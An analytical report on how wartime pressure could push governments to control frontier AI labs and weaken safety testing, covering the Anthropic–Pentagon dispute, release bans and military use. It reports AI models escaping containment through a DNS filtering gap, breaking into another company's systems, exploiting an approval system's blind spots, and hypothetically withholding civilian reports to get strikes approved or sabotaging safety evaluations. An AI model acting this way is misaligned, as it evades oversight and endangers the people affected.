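| What the state decides | What control looks like | How far Washington has gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Labs report training runs and test results to officials | A 2023 order required reports but is no longer in force. Labs now share models voluntarily |
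| Release | Officials can delay or stop a new model | The government took two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days in 2026 |
| Access | The military gets a model first, or on its own terms | The Pentagon wants all its AI contracts to allow any lawful use |
| Research direction | Officials choose what a lab trains or studies | No known order to retrain a model |
| Ownership | The state holds shares or the whole company | A stake in the chipmaker Intel. Trump has shown interest in stakes in AI labs |

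### Nationalization, requisition and state projects

Under nationalization in the strict sense, the state becomes the owner. In a requisition, the state takes over property temporarily, while the owners keep their title and get compensation. Under soft nationalization, the government gains more control over private companies, but their owners stay the same. A government can also leave the companies alone and build its own project.

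In December 1917, U.S. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads, whose competing owners had let freight pile up on the way to the eastern ports, and the government ran their lines as one system. This came close to nationalization, but it was a very large requisition, since shareholders kept their title and received payments based on earlier profits, and the companies got their railroads back in March 1920. A wartime government could requisition the labs' data centers in the same way, pooling them under one manager and promising to return them.

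Courts can block a requisition, even during a war. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do it. The original Defense Production Act included a limited power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Another law still lets the president, in wartime, take over a plant that refuses compulsory military orders, but a court would have to decide whether an AI lab counts as a plant.

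The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a state AI project. From 1942 the US government paid for new laboratories and factories, recruited leading physicists, and hired companies such as DuPont to build and run plants. An AI project would differ because private companies already have the best researchers, the best models and nearly all the chips. In a shortage the government couldn't buy a comparable supply of chips, so it would have to start by taking them from those companies.

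Soft nationalization seems the most likely outcome in the United States. The Cairo Review predicts that the labs will come to resemble defense contractors, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. A direct government takeover would raise questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution that nobody could settle quickly.

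### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon's contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it couldn't see the military's prompts and couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

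In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, its AI model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

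Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were contradictory because they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

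The ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was potentially the most damaging part. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that Amazon and Google are Pentagon contractors and also supply Anthropic's computing power, so Hegseth's order, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from the chips it runs on. It compared the order to the start of a "partial nationalization" of the industry. (Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.) This threat would be far more serious in a chip shortage, because no other supplier would have a million spare accelerators.

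OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within about a day. It claimed three red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These sounded at least as strict as Anthropic's, but Endrias and Rozenshtein noted that the published wording might amount to little more than "all lawful use," because it tied the limits to laws and Pentagon policies that the government can change. If so, the Pentagon controlled the limits it accepted from OpenAI, unlike those it had rejected from Anthropic.

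### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation on March 26 and permanently blocked it on August 27. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully, MeriTalk reported.

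The D.C. Circuit appeals court was more sympathetic to the government. On April 8 it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, citing an "active military conflict," a reference to Iran. On September 25 it upheld the exclusion 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), rejecting the retaliation claim. It concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation.

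The judges disagreed partly because the laws differ. The law in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary," while the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person," which could more easily include an American supplier. The judges also read the same events differently. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The appeals court thought the resulting dispute gave the Pentagon reason to doubt whether Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

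On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. So far, Anthropic has won under one law and lost under the other.

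The principle behind the dispute is harder to judge than the designation itself. AFPI, a Trump-aligned think tank, argues that a company can decline military business but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." That position is reasonable, and the Pentagon could have acted on it by ending the contract. Anthropic worries that companies will be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

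Courts would probably defer to the government more in a war over Taiwan than they did during the Iran war, though Lin's rulings and the steel case show that this deference has limits. A lawsuit also takes months, and even a lab that expected to win might not survive that long without its cloud suppliers.

### Could the government make a lab change its model?

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on that use of it. Rozenshtein analyzes the legal question separately for each kind of government demand.

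The easier demand is for Claude without its usage restrictions. The government would argue that this is the same product, with the same weights, under a different contract. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells, so the government is asking for a product that Anthropic offers to nobody. The regulations let a company turn away a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override the refusal. The government could also use the Act's allocation power. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of that power somewhat favors the government, though neither side has a sure case.

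Forced retraining would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly let the government demand a product that a company doesn't make. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has been reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague wording, and recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason.

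The nearest precedent for forcing a lab to retrain its model is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a New York judge refused to order in one case. The FBI relied on a much weaker law than the government could use against an AI lab, so that dispute is a limited guide to how courts would rule. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a lab's choices about how its model behaves count as speech, which courts have not decided.

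The two demands may be difficult to separate in practice. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a blogger who used to work at a frontier lab, describes a scenario in which the military wins access to Claude without contractual limits, but Claude still refuses some tasks because training built the refusals into its weights. The military then demands a retrained version. The D.C. Circuit found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. An order for the existing model might therefore be of little use to the military without an order to retrain it.

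A lab might agree to retrain a model before any court ruled, because defying an order under the Act is a crime. It would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to block the order. If chips were short, officials would also have the easier option of giving more of them to labs that trained the models the military wanted, without invoking a power to compel retraining.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's best models in June

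The government also showed in 2026 that it could control a model's release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on July 1.

The order affected Fable 5, the public version of a model called Mythos 5. Anthropic had earlier given only selected organizations access to Mythos because the model was good at finding security flaws. The Cairo Review reports that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but they published no evidence. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly raised the concern. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

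Days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that made government access to new models voluntary and rejected a licensing system. The Commerce Department was still able to remove a product from the market without a new law or a public hearing. According to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the decision, and nobody had settled who had the authority to make it.

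Officials could use export controls even more easily in a war with China, because they could argue that any public model would help the Chinese military. The June case suggests that a lab would comply immediately and dispute the reasons later.

### Which triggers a war would pull

The Cairo Review predicts that US government control will grow in stages. The first is visibility, through reports, evaluations and security requirements. In the second, which it calls conditional permission, the government gains a say over risky releases and over who can use a model. The third is operational integration, with classified development, secure facilities and government direction of computing capacity. Nationalization becomes a serious option only if these fail or a crisis occurs.

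The essay lists four triggers that could move Washington to the third stage or beyond.

| Trigger | Would a Taiwan war pull it? |
| --- | --- |
| A model crosses a recognized threshold in hacking, biology, AI research or strategic planning | Not directly. Mythos has already partly pulled it |
| Officials learn too late about a major training run or release | Possibly, if labs moved chips between projects in a hurry |
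| The military comes to depend on frontier models | Almost certainly |
| A geopolitical shock, such as a rival pairing frontier models with its armed forces | Very likely, once the PLA used AI in combat |

Military dependence on AI companies matters most, because it would give officials a reason to demand both guaranteed access and the power to override a lab's decisions. The Pentagon can replace a supplier over several months in peacetime, but it might be unable to during a campaign, when it would also have less patience with the supplier's terms.

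In a war, the US government would probably reach the third stage within months. Rationing already amounts to government direction of computing capacity, and the military would want secure copies of the best models. It is less clear whether officials would go further. They would have little time to take over a lab in a short war, and little reason to if the lab cooperated. Seizure seems most likely in a long war in which one lab is clearly ahead and refuses an important request.

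### How China steers its labs

Beijing could take over its AI companies, but an essay in The Cairo Review argues that it has less need to because it already has many ways to direct them, which the essay calls "state steering." Developers must register their models with regulators. The state can also use data rules, security reviews and government contracts, and it can decide which companies get time on state-backed computers.

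Beijing also has reasons to be cautious about taking control of AI labs. Chinese labs depend on elite engineers, open research, paying customers and competition with one another, and a lab that lost its best people or answered mainly to officials could fall behind even with privileged access to chips. China has therefore been building infrastructure around the labs. Its current five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services, model evaluation, and a national system for monitoring and dispatching compute. In a war, the government could use that system to ration compute.

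The essay lists five conditions under which Beijing might take harder measures:

- An indispensable lab resists state guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- A war or acute crisis breaks out, including one over Taiwan.
- American labs cross a dangerous threshold of ability while China depends on private companies that don't share the state's aims.
- The state loses control over compute, for example because labs rely on foreign data centers.

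A war would meet the third condition by definition and make the fourth more worrying to Beijing. It might remove the fifth, because American cloud companies would probably cut off their Chinese customers.

Even then, The Cairo Review expects Beijing to begin with tighter licensing, a stronger Communist Party presence inside the companies, mandatory government access, and direct instructions. Beijing would formally seize a lab only if it was both essential and unmanageable. So China starts with much more control over its labs than the United States has over its own, but it may be no closer to owning them.

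The essay also finds no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American labs already supply the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. A war could therefore change Chinese labs' work more abruptly, although outsiders might see little of the change. Chinese policy calls for military AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable," but the state ultimately decides what that means. A Chinese lab that objected to a military use would be unlikely to publish its objection and even less likely to win in court.

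### Whether state control would make AI safer

Government control could make AI development safer by reducing competition. If Washington merged the leading American labs, they would no longer race one another to release models, and the combined project might have enough of a lead over China to take more time for alignment work. But the race with China would continue, and the merged project would have more compute than any single lab. In a war, officials would be under pressure to use that compute to speed up development.

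Governments can also protect secrets in ways that companies can't, for example by vetting staff and moving model weights to guarded facilities. This could make theft by China much harder, but not impossible. Despite the Manhattan Project's strict security, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

Control over release has a clearer benefit, because officials can stop a dangerous model from reaching criminals. It does little about dangers from the government's own use of the model. According to The Cairo Review, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks while the public had no access to it. A wartime government could keep a model off the market for safety reasons and still rush it into military use.

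Government control would reduce outside scrutiny. The public knows a lot about the Pentagon dispute because Anthropic, as a private company, could refuse, talk to the press and sue, and the lawsuit made internal emails and memos public. Researchers inside a state project who thought a model was unsafe would have none of those options. They could complain to their superiors, who might themselves want the model quickly.

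Government control could also drive out staff. In jhallard's scenario, a lab under government pressure first loses a few senior alignment researchers, who have strong convictions and enough money to leave. Other teams slow down as they reorganize, investors grow nervous, and the government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier. The scenario is invented, but employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, which suggests that many researchers care about these limits.

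War might make researchers less likely to leave over government control. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, and some AI researchers would feel the same about China. They would also have fewer places to go if every lab was under similar control. Even a small loss could be bad for safety, because the first people to leave would be the ones most likely to object to a reckless decision.

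The most serious objection to government control is that it could concentrate power. Anthropic's two restrictions covered mass surveillance of Americans and killing without a human decision, both of which become more dangerous if one small group controls the technology. If the executive branch ran the only frontier project, no outside supplier could refuse to support these uses. AFPI is right that elected officials have a better claim than company executives to decide how the country fights. But presidential control is not the same as democratic control, and Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write the rules for military AI. Congress had not done so before the dispute, and it would be less likely to do so carefully during a war.

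The government can get most of the safety benefits without owning the labs, because it can set security standards, inspect models and stop a release while they remain private. Secrecy and forced retraining do more harm, and they become more likely as the government moves from inspecting models and controlling releases to directing research. A wartime government concerned about safety would therefore do best to stop at the milder forms of control, but its military needs would push it toward directing research.

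Wartime controls can also outlast the war. Wilson's government returned the railroads about 16 months after the fighting stopped, but nuclear research stayed under government control after 1945, and a 1946 law made most information about atomic weapons secret by default. Officials would probably see frontier AI as more like nuclear research than the railroads, especially if they believed AI had helped them win.

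## What would happen to safety testing

Federal law requires almost none of the safety checks that American frontier models go through, so a wartime government could weaken testing without repealing any law. The labs could also weaken it by testing less or by using exceptions already in their own rules.

### The checks on a new model in late 2026

Safety checks start during training. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity while it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out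 a real breach, and if they can't, they should pause the work.

Once training ends, the lab's own safety tests can take from a few days to several weeks. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI also reviews a model before its own staff can use it, and again before release. Staff use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. In one case, a model built for long tasks learned the blind spots of an approval system and used them to get around it. OpenAI stopped using the model internally, rebuilt its safeguards and wrote new tests based on the failures.

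Outside testers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute often get early access too. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and about four with GPT-5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with the labs. In 2025 it found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

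The newest check comes from an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Officials use classified tests to measure how good a model is at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model." The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners," chosen by the developer and the government together. These partners get the model early so they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

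| Check | How long it takes | Who can waive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring during training | Continuous | The lab |
| Internal evaluations | Days to several weeks | The lab's leadership |
| Use by the lab's own staff | No fixed period | The lab |
| Outside testers | Three or four weeks for METR in 2025 | The lab, by refusing access |
| CAISI testing | No fixed period | The lab or the Commerce Department |
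| Access under the June order | Up to 30 days | The lab, by not taking part, or the government, by taking less time |

Some of these checks can run at the same time, so together they may delay a release by only a month or two. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the June order's process is voluntary. But a lab might hesitate to refuse access after the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models that month.

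### Four ways to relax a test

A lab might skip a test before releasing a model, perhaps because only the military will use the model. Skipped tests are the easiest kind of relaxation to notice, as long as somebody publishes a list of the tests.

Shortening a test is harder to notice, because the lab could still truthfully report that it had run the test and found nothing. A shortened test can do nearly as much damage if the failure is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 day-long tasks. A lab that runs 100 copies of the model at once for 30 days completes 3,000 tasks and has a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.999^3000). If it cuts the test to three days, it completes 300 tasks and the chance falls to 26%.

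If officials classify the results, the test itself may be just as good, but outside researchers can't check it for mistakes and other labs can't learn from it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already lets the company remove material from the risk reports it publishes every three to six months to comply with national security restrictions. When a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out something important, outside reviewers get a fuller version and 30 days to comment. But even they don't see what the law forbids Anthropic to share, which could be the most important part in a war.

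Finally, a lab or the government can release a model despite a bad result. A war could also change what counts as a bad result. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. That was a reason for stronger safeguards in peacetime, but a military at war with China might want the model sooner because of it.

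Officials seem most likely to shorten safety tests and classify them, because they could defend both changes without admitting that they had lowered a standard. Tests of hacking ability would probably continue, since the military would want the results.

### What the labs' own rules allow

Anthropic used to have the clearest commitment to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy required it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead."

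The July 2026 version of the policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations. "Highly capable" means, roughly, that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
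- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In other cases Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing but doesn't promise to. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the same risks anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

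The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It describes some measures as recommendations to the whole industry and warns that whether Google adopts them may depend on whether other developers do.

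Wartime secrecy would affect these rules differently. Anthropic's commitments apply only when it has good evidence about its competitors. During a war it would have little evidence about Chinese labs, and perhaps not much about American labs doing classified work, so both commitments could lapse for lack of evidence. OpenAI needs evidence before it can weaken its safeguards, so secrecy would, on paper, keep them in place. That makes OpenAI's rule better suited to a war, although under pressure the company could decide that an intelligence briefing was enough evidence.

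### Would OpenAI have halted training in a war?

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model was working on a search task that should have limited it to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used the gap to contact a chatbot on the public internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run by hand.

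OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all of its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, was based on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training resumed on October 1.

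In a war, OpenAI would almost certainly still have stopped the run itself, because a model with an unplanned internet connection could expose secrets to Chinese intelligence. Military officials would care about that at least as much as the company did.

The wider pause is much less certain. In September OpenAI was under public pressure to look careful, while the Senate investigated the Hugging Face breach and the company planned a stock market listing. Its main rival, Anthropic, was under similar pressure. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in mid-August that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. By early September it had paused training too, after a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Fortune (2026) described the two companies as apparently competing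 to show which was more attuned to safety. A war would give the public and Congress other things to worry about, and officials might stop foreign institutes from testing American models.

An 11-day pause might seem minor in a war that lasts months, especially since other users could take over the idle chips. But this pause also stopped the models from using tools in training and research, and during a war cyber defenders might be waiting for the next model or for fixes to the current one. Officials could ask for exemptions or order the work to continue. In wartime, OpenAI would most likely stop the run, exempt military work from any wider pause, and keep the incident secret.

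Secrecy would make it harder to find the remaining problems. After the halt, OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI could run its own tests in secret, if it had the chips, but outside groups would need clearances that most of their staff don't have.

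### The argument that war erodes testing

The argument starts from the claim that delay does more harm in wartime. This is clearly true of a model that could help the armed forces or protect a power grid, but much less so of a new consumer chatbot. Testing would also take up chips when they are scarcer. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much inference compute as the work being monitored. It also reports that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, at a time when it could still buy more chips.

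A simple example shows how this could change the amount of testing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw that would do 100 units of damage, and each week of testing halves the chance that the flaw goes unnoticed. The first week of testing prevents 5 units of expected damage, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.6. If each week of delay does 1 unit of harm, the lab should test for three weeks. If war raises that harm to 4 units, the lab should stop after one week, which leaves four times as much expected damage from the flaw.

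But war could also make the flaw more dangerous, for instance if the model now helps run air defenses. If the damage rises to 400 units, three weeks of testing is worth it again. So the harm from delay doesn't by itself justify less testing. The argument also depends on the people in charge caring more about that harm than about the damage from a flaw.

A war would probably shorten safety testing, because commanders would notice a late tool but nobody would see the accidents that testing prevented. Ordinary competition already has this effect. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI, which had spent six months testing GPT-4, was giving some testers only days with newer models. War would add pressure from the government, the only body outside the labs that might otherwise insist on more time.

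The next premise is that these people can waive the tests, which is easy to accept because labs or officials can waive everything in the table above. The last premise is that less testing would let serious failures through. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities emerged only after two months. But OpenAI's formal evaluations missed the failures of its long-running model even without a war, so cutting tests like those might do less harm than it seems. Limited use of the model by staff matters more because it did catch the failures, and a lab in a hurry could easily cut it short.

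### The argument that war makes testing stricter

Armed forces need equipment that works, and they have their own test ranges and inspectors to check it. An officer who has lost people to a faulty tool won't want another from the same supplier. A war would also make labs guard more carefully against spies and the theft of model weights. On this view, a commercial lab may suffer little from an embarrassing failure, but a failure in battle has immediate consequences that force people to fix it.

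This is convincing for security. Many of the measures that stop a model from reaching the internet also make it harder for a spy to steal the weights, so a wartime government would want them for its own reasons. It is also fairly convincing for failures that users can see, such as a program that crashes or misreads a map. (The next section covers what happens when the military uses unreliable models anyway.)

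This argument is much less convincing for alignment. A model that behaves well when it recognizes a test and badly elsewhere might pass every military trial. If it subtly sabotaged the next model's safety evaluation, combat would not reveal the sabotage. A military buyer would also care mostly about whether a model follows orders, and might count a refusal to do something dangerous as a defect.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

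The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo shows that even obvious failures can take a long time to fix. The Navy developed it in the 1930s with a secret magnetic exploder meant to go off beneath a ship's keel. Because torpedoes were expensive and budgets were small, the Navy had tested the exploder against a real target with only two live shots, in 1926, and one failed.

American submarine captains began reporting problems soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Torpedoes passed under ships, exploded too early, or hit without exploding. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the design, tended to blame the crews. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood had his submariners in Australia fire torpedoes through a fishing net, and the holes showed that they were running about 10 feet too deep. The Pacific Fleet turned off the magnetic exploder a year later. This exposed a third fault,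 a firing pin that often jammed when a torpedo hit a ship squarely. Crews didn't have a dependable torpedo until the fall of 1943, almost two years into the war.

The case suggests that battle doesn't quickly force people to fix failures. Enemy ships were sailing away from direct hits, yet the fixes took 21 months, partly because each fault hid the others and partly because the people who had approved the design also judged the complaints. The case doesn't show that war makes people test less, because the Navy had already skimped on testing in peacetime. Lockwood's net was a cheap test by someone outside the Bureau. Outside testers could also run cheap tests on AI models if they still had access.

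### Emergency authorization of medicines

Medicine is a more hopeful example. Congress created the current system of emergency use authorization in 2004, after the 2001 anthrax attacks. The first product authorized under it was an anthrax vaccine for American troops. In an emergency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can allow a product that "may be effective" if its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. This standard is lower than the one for full approval, but the FDA still needs evidence.

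For Covid-19 vaccines, the FDA set a stricter standard in advance. It wanted a vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases and asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose. The White House objected to the follow-up requirement, which made a vaccine before the November 2020 election very unlikely, but the FDA published it anyway. Pfizer applied on November 20 with data from a trial of about 44,000 people, and the FDA authorized its vaccine three weeks later. Companies still ran large trials, but saved time by overlapping trial stages and manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

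The FDA did worse when it acted on thin evidence. In March 2020 it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted, for some hospitalized Covid-19 patients. It revoked the authorization 11 weeks later, after better studies found no benefit. Revoking permission to use an AI model might be harder, because the military could already have a copy of the weights on its own computers.

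An AI lab could copy the vaccine makers' approach by running its evaluations at the same time as outside testing and a small, closely watched military trial. But the FDA could refuse to lower its standard because it had legal authority over the vaccines and had published the minimum it would accept before the data arrived. CAISI has no such authority over AI models and has published no such minimum. Unless someone writes a minimum standard for emergency releases before a war, officials will have to write one while the military waits for the model.

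## Using AI models in the war before they are reliable

If a military gets a model before anyone has finished testing it, some of the model's faults will first appear in combat. These can be failures of reliability or of alignment, which need different remedies.

An unreliable model tries to do its task but gets it wrong. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times cites these figures from Pentagon data published in 2024, so Maven may have improved since.

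A misaligned model pursues something its users didn't intend, however skilled it is. Suppose developers train a planning agent by rewarding it for every target that a commander approves. The agent might learn to leave out a report that families live next door to a target, even though it had found and understood the report. Training on more pictures taken in fog would make Maven more reliable, but making the planning agent more skilled would only make it better at getting targets approved.

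Nearly all the public evidence from the wars of 2026 concerns reliability. Misalignment would be harder to detect, because people could not easily tell whether a model had withheld a report or nobody had written one.

### What a mistake could do

| Use | What an error could do | Who might catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation and logistics | Send spare parts to the wrong base | People at the base, within days |
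| Intelligence analysis | Put a false claim in a briefing that others rely on | Another analyst who checks the source |
| Cyber operations | Spread malware beyond its target, as Russia's NotPetya attack did in 2017 | Hardly anyone, once the malware is loose |
| Target selection | Put a school on a strike list | A reviewer, who may have only minutes |
| Autonomous weapons | Attack the wrong vehicle | Often nobody |
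| Advice to leaders | Make a dangerous escalation look safe | The leader or another adviser |

The table is ordered roughly from the least serious consequences to the most serious. Armed forces will probably adopt models fastest for the uses near the top, where mistakes seem less serious. But an error in one of those uses can lead to a worse one further down. For example, a mistranslated phone call can end up in an intelligence report that is then used to choose a target.

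### Frontier models in Venezuela and Iran

According to the American Security Project's *Is the Pentagon Overstepping with its Threats to Anthropic?*, the US military reportedly used Claude in its January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. This was the first reported use of a frontier model in a major operation that year. Claude was then the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its exact role in the operation is unclear, and no errors are publicly known.

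More is known about the war with Iran, which began on February 28. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software. Maven lets staff plan a strike in a single program and cuts hours or days of work to minutes. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It isn't clear how many of these an AI system proposed.

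The worst known error came on the first day, when a strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays the fullest account of the strike, which Bloomberg published in September. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Satellite pictures taken years before the attack showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts noticed the changes, but nobody put them into the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Officials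 familiar with the investigation also blamed rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

Other unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead. The two accounts are compatible, since people let the database go out of date and a process built for speed then gave reviewers little time to question it. Neither account establishes that a language model misidentified the school.

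*Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude was part of the Pentagon's targeting platform, but that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June he didn't know what role it had played in the strike on the school. If Claude did contribute, its developers may not have the information they need to fix the problem.

### The NSA and Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, reportedly tried Anthropic's Mythos AI on its own systems first, then used it to look for flaws in Microsoft's, and later began exploring offensive uses, according to *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026).

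Anthropic had reportedly placed about six engineers inside the NSA. Two people familiar with the arrangement told the Financial Times that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran, according to Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*. It is unclear whether the engineers only helped set up the model or also took part in live operations. No mistakes by Mythos have become public.

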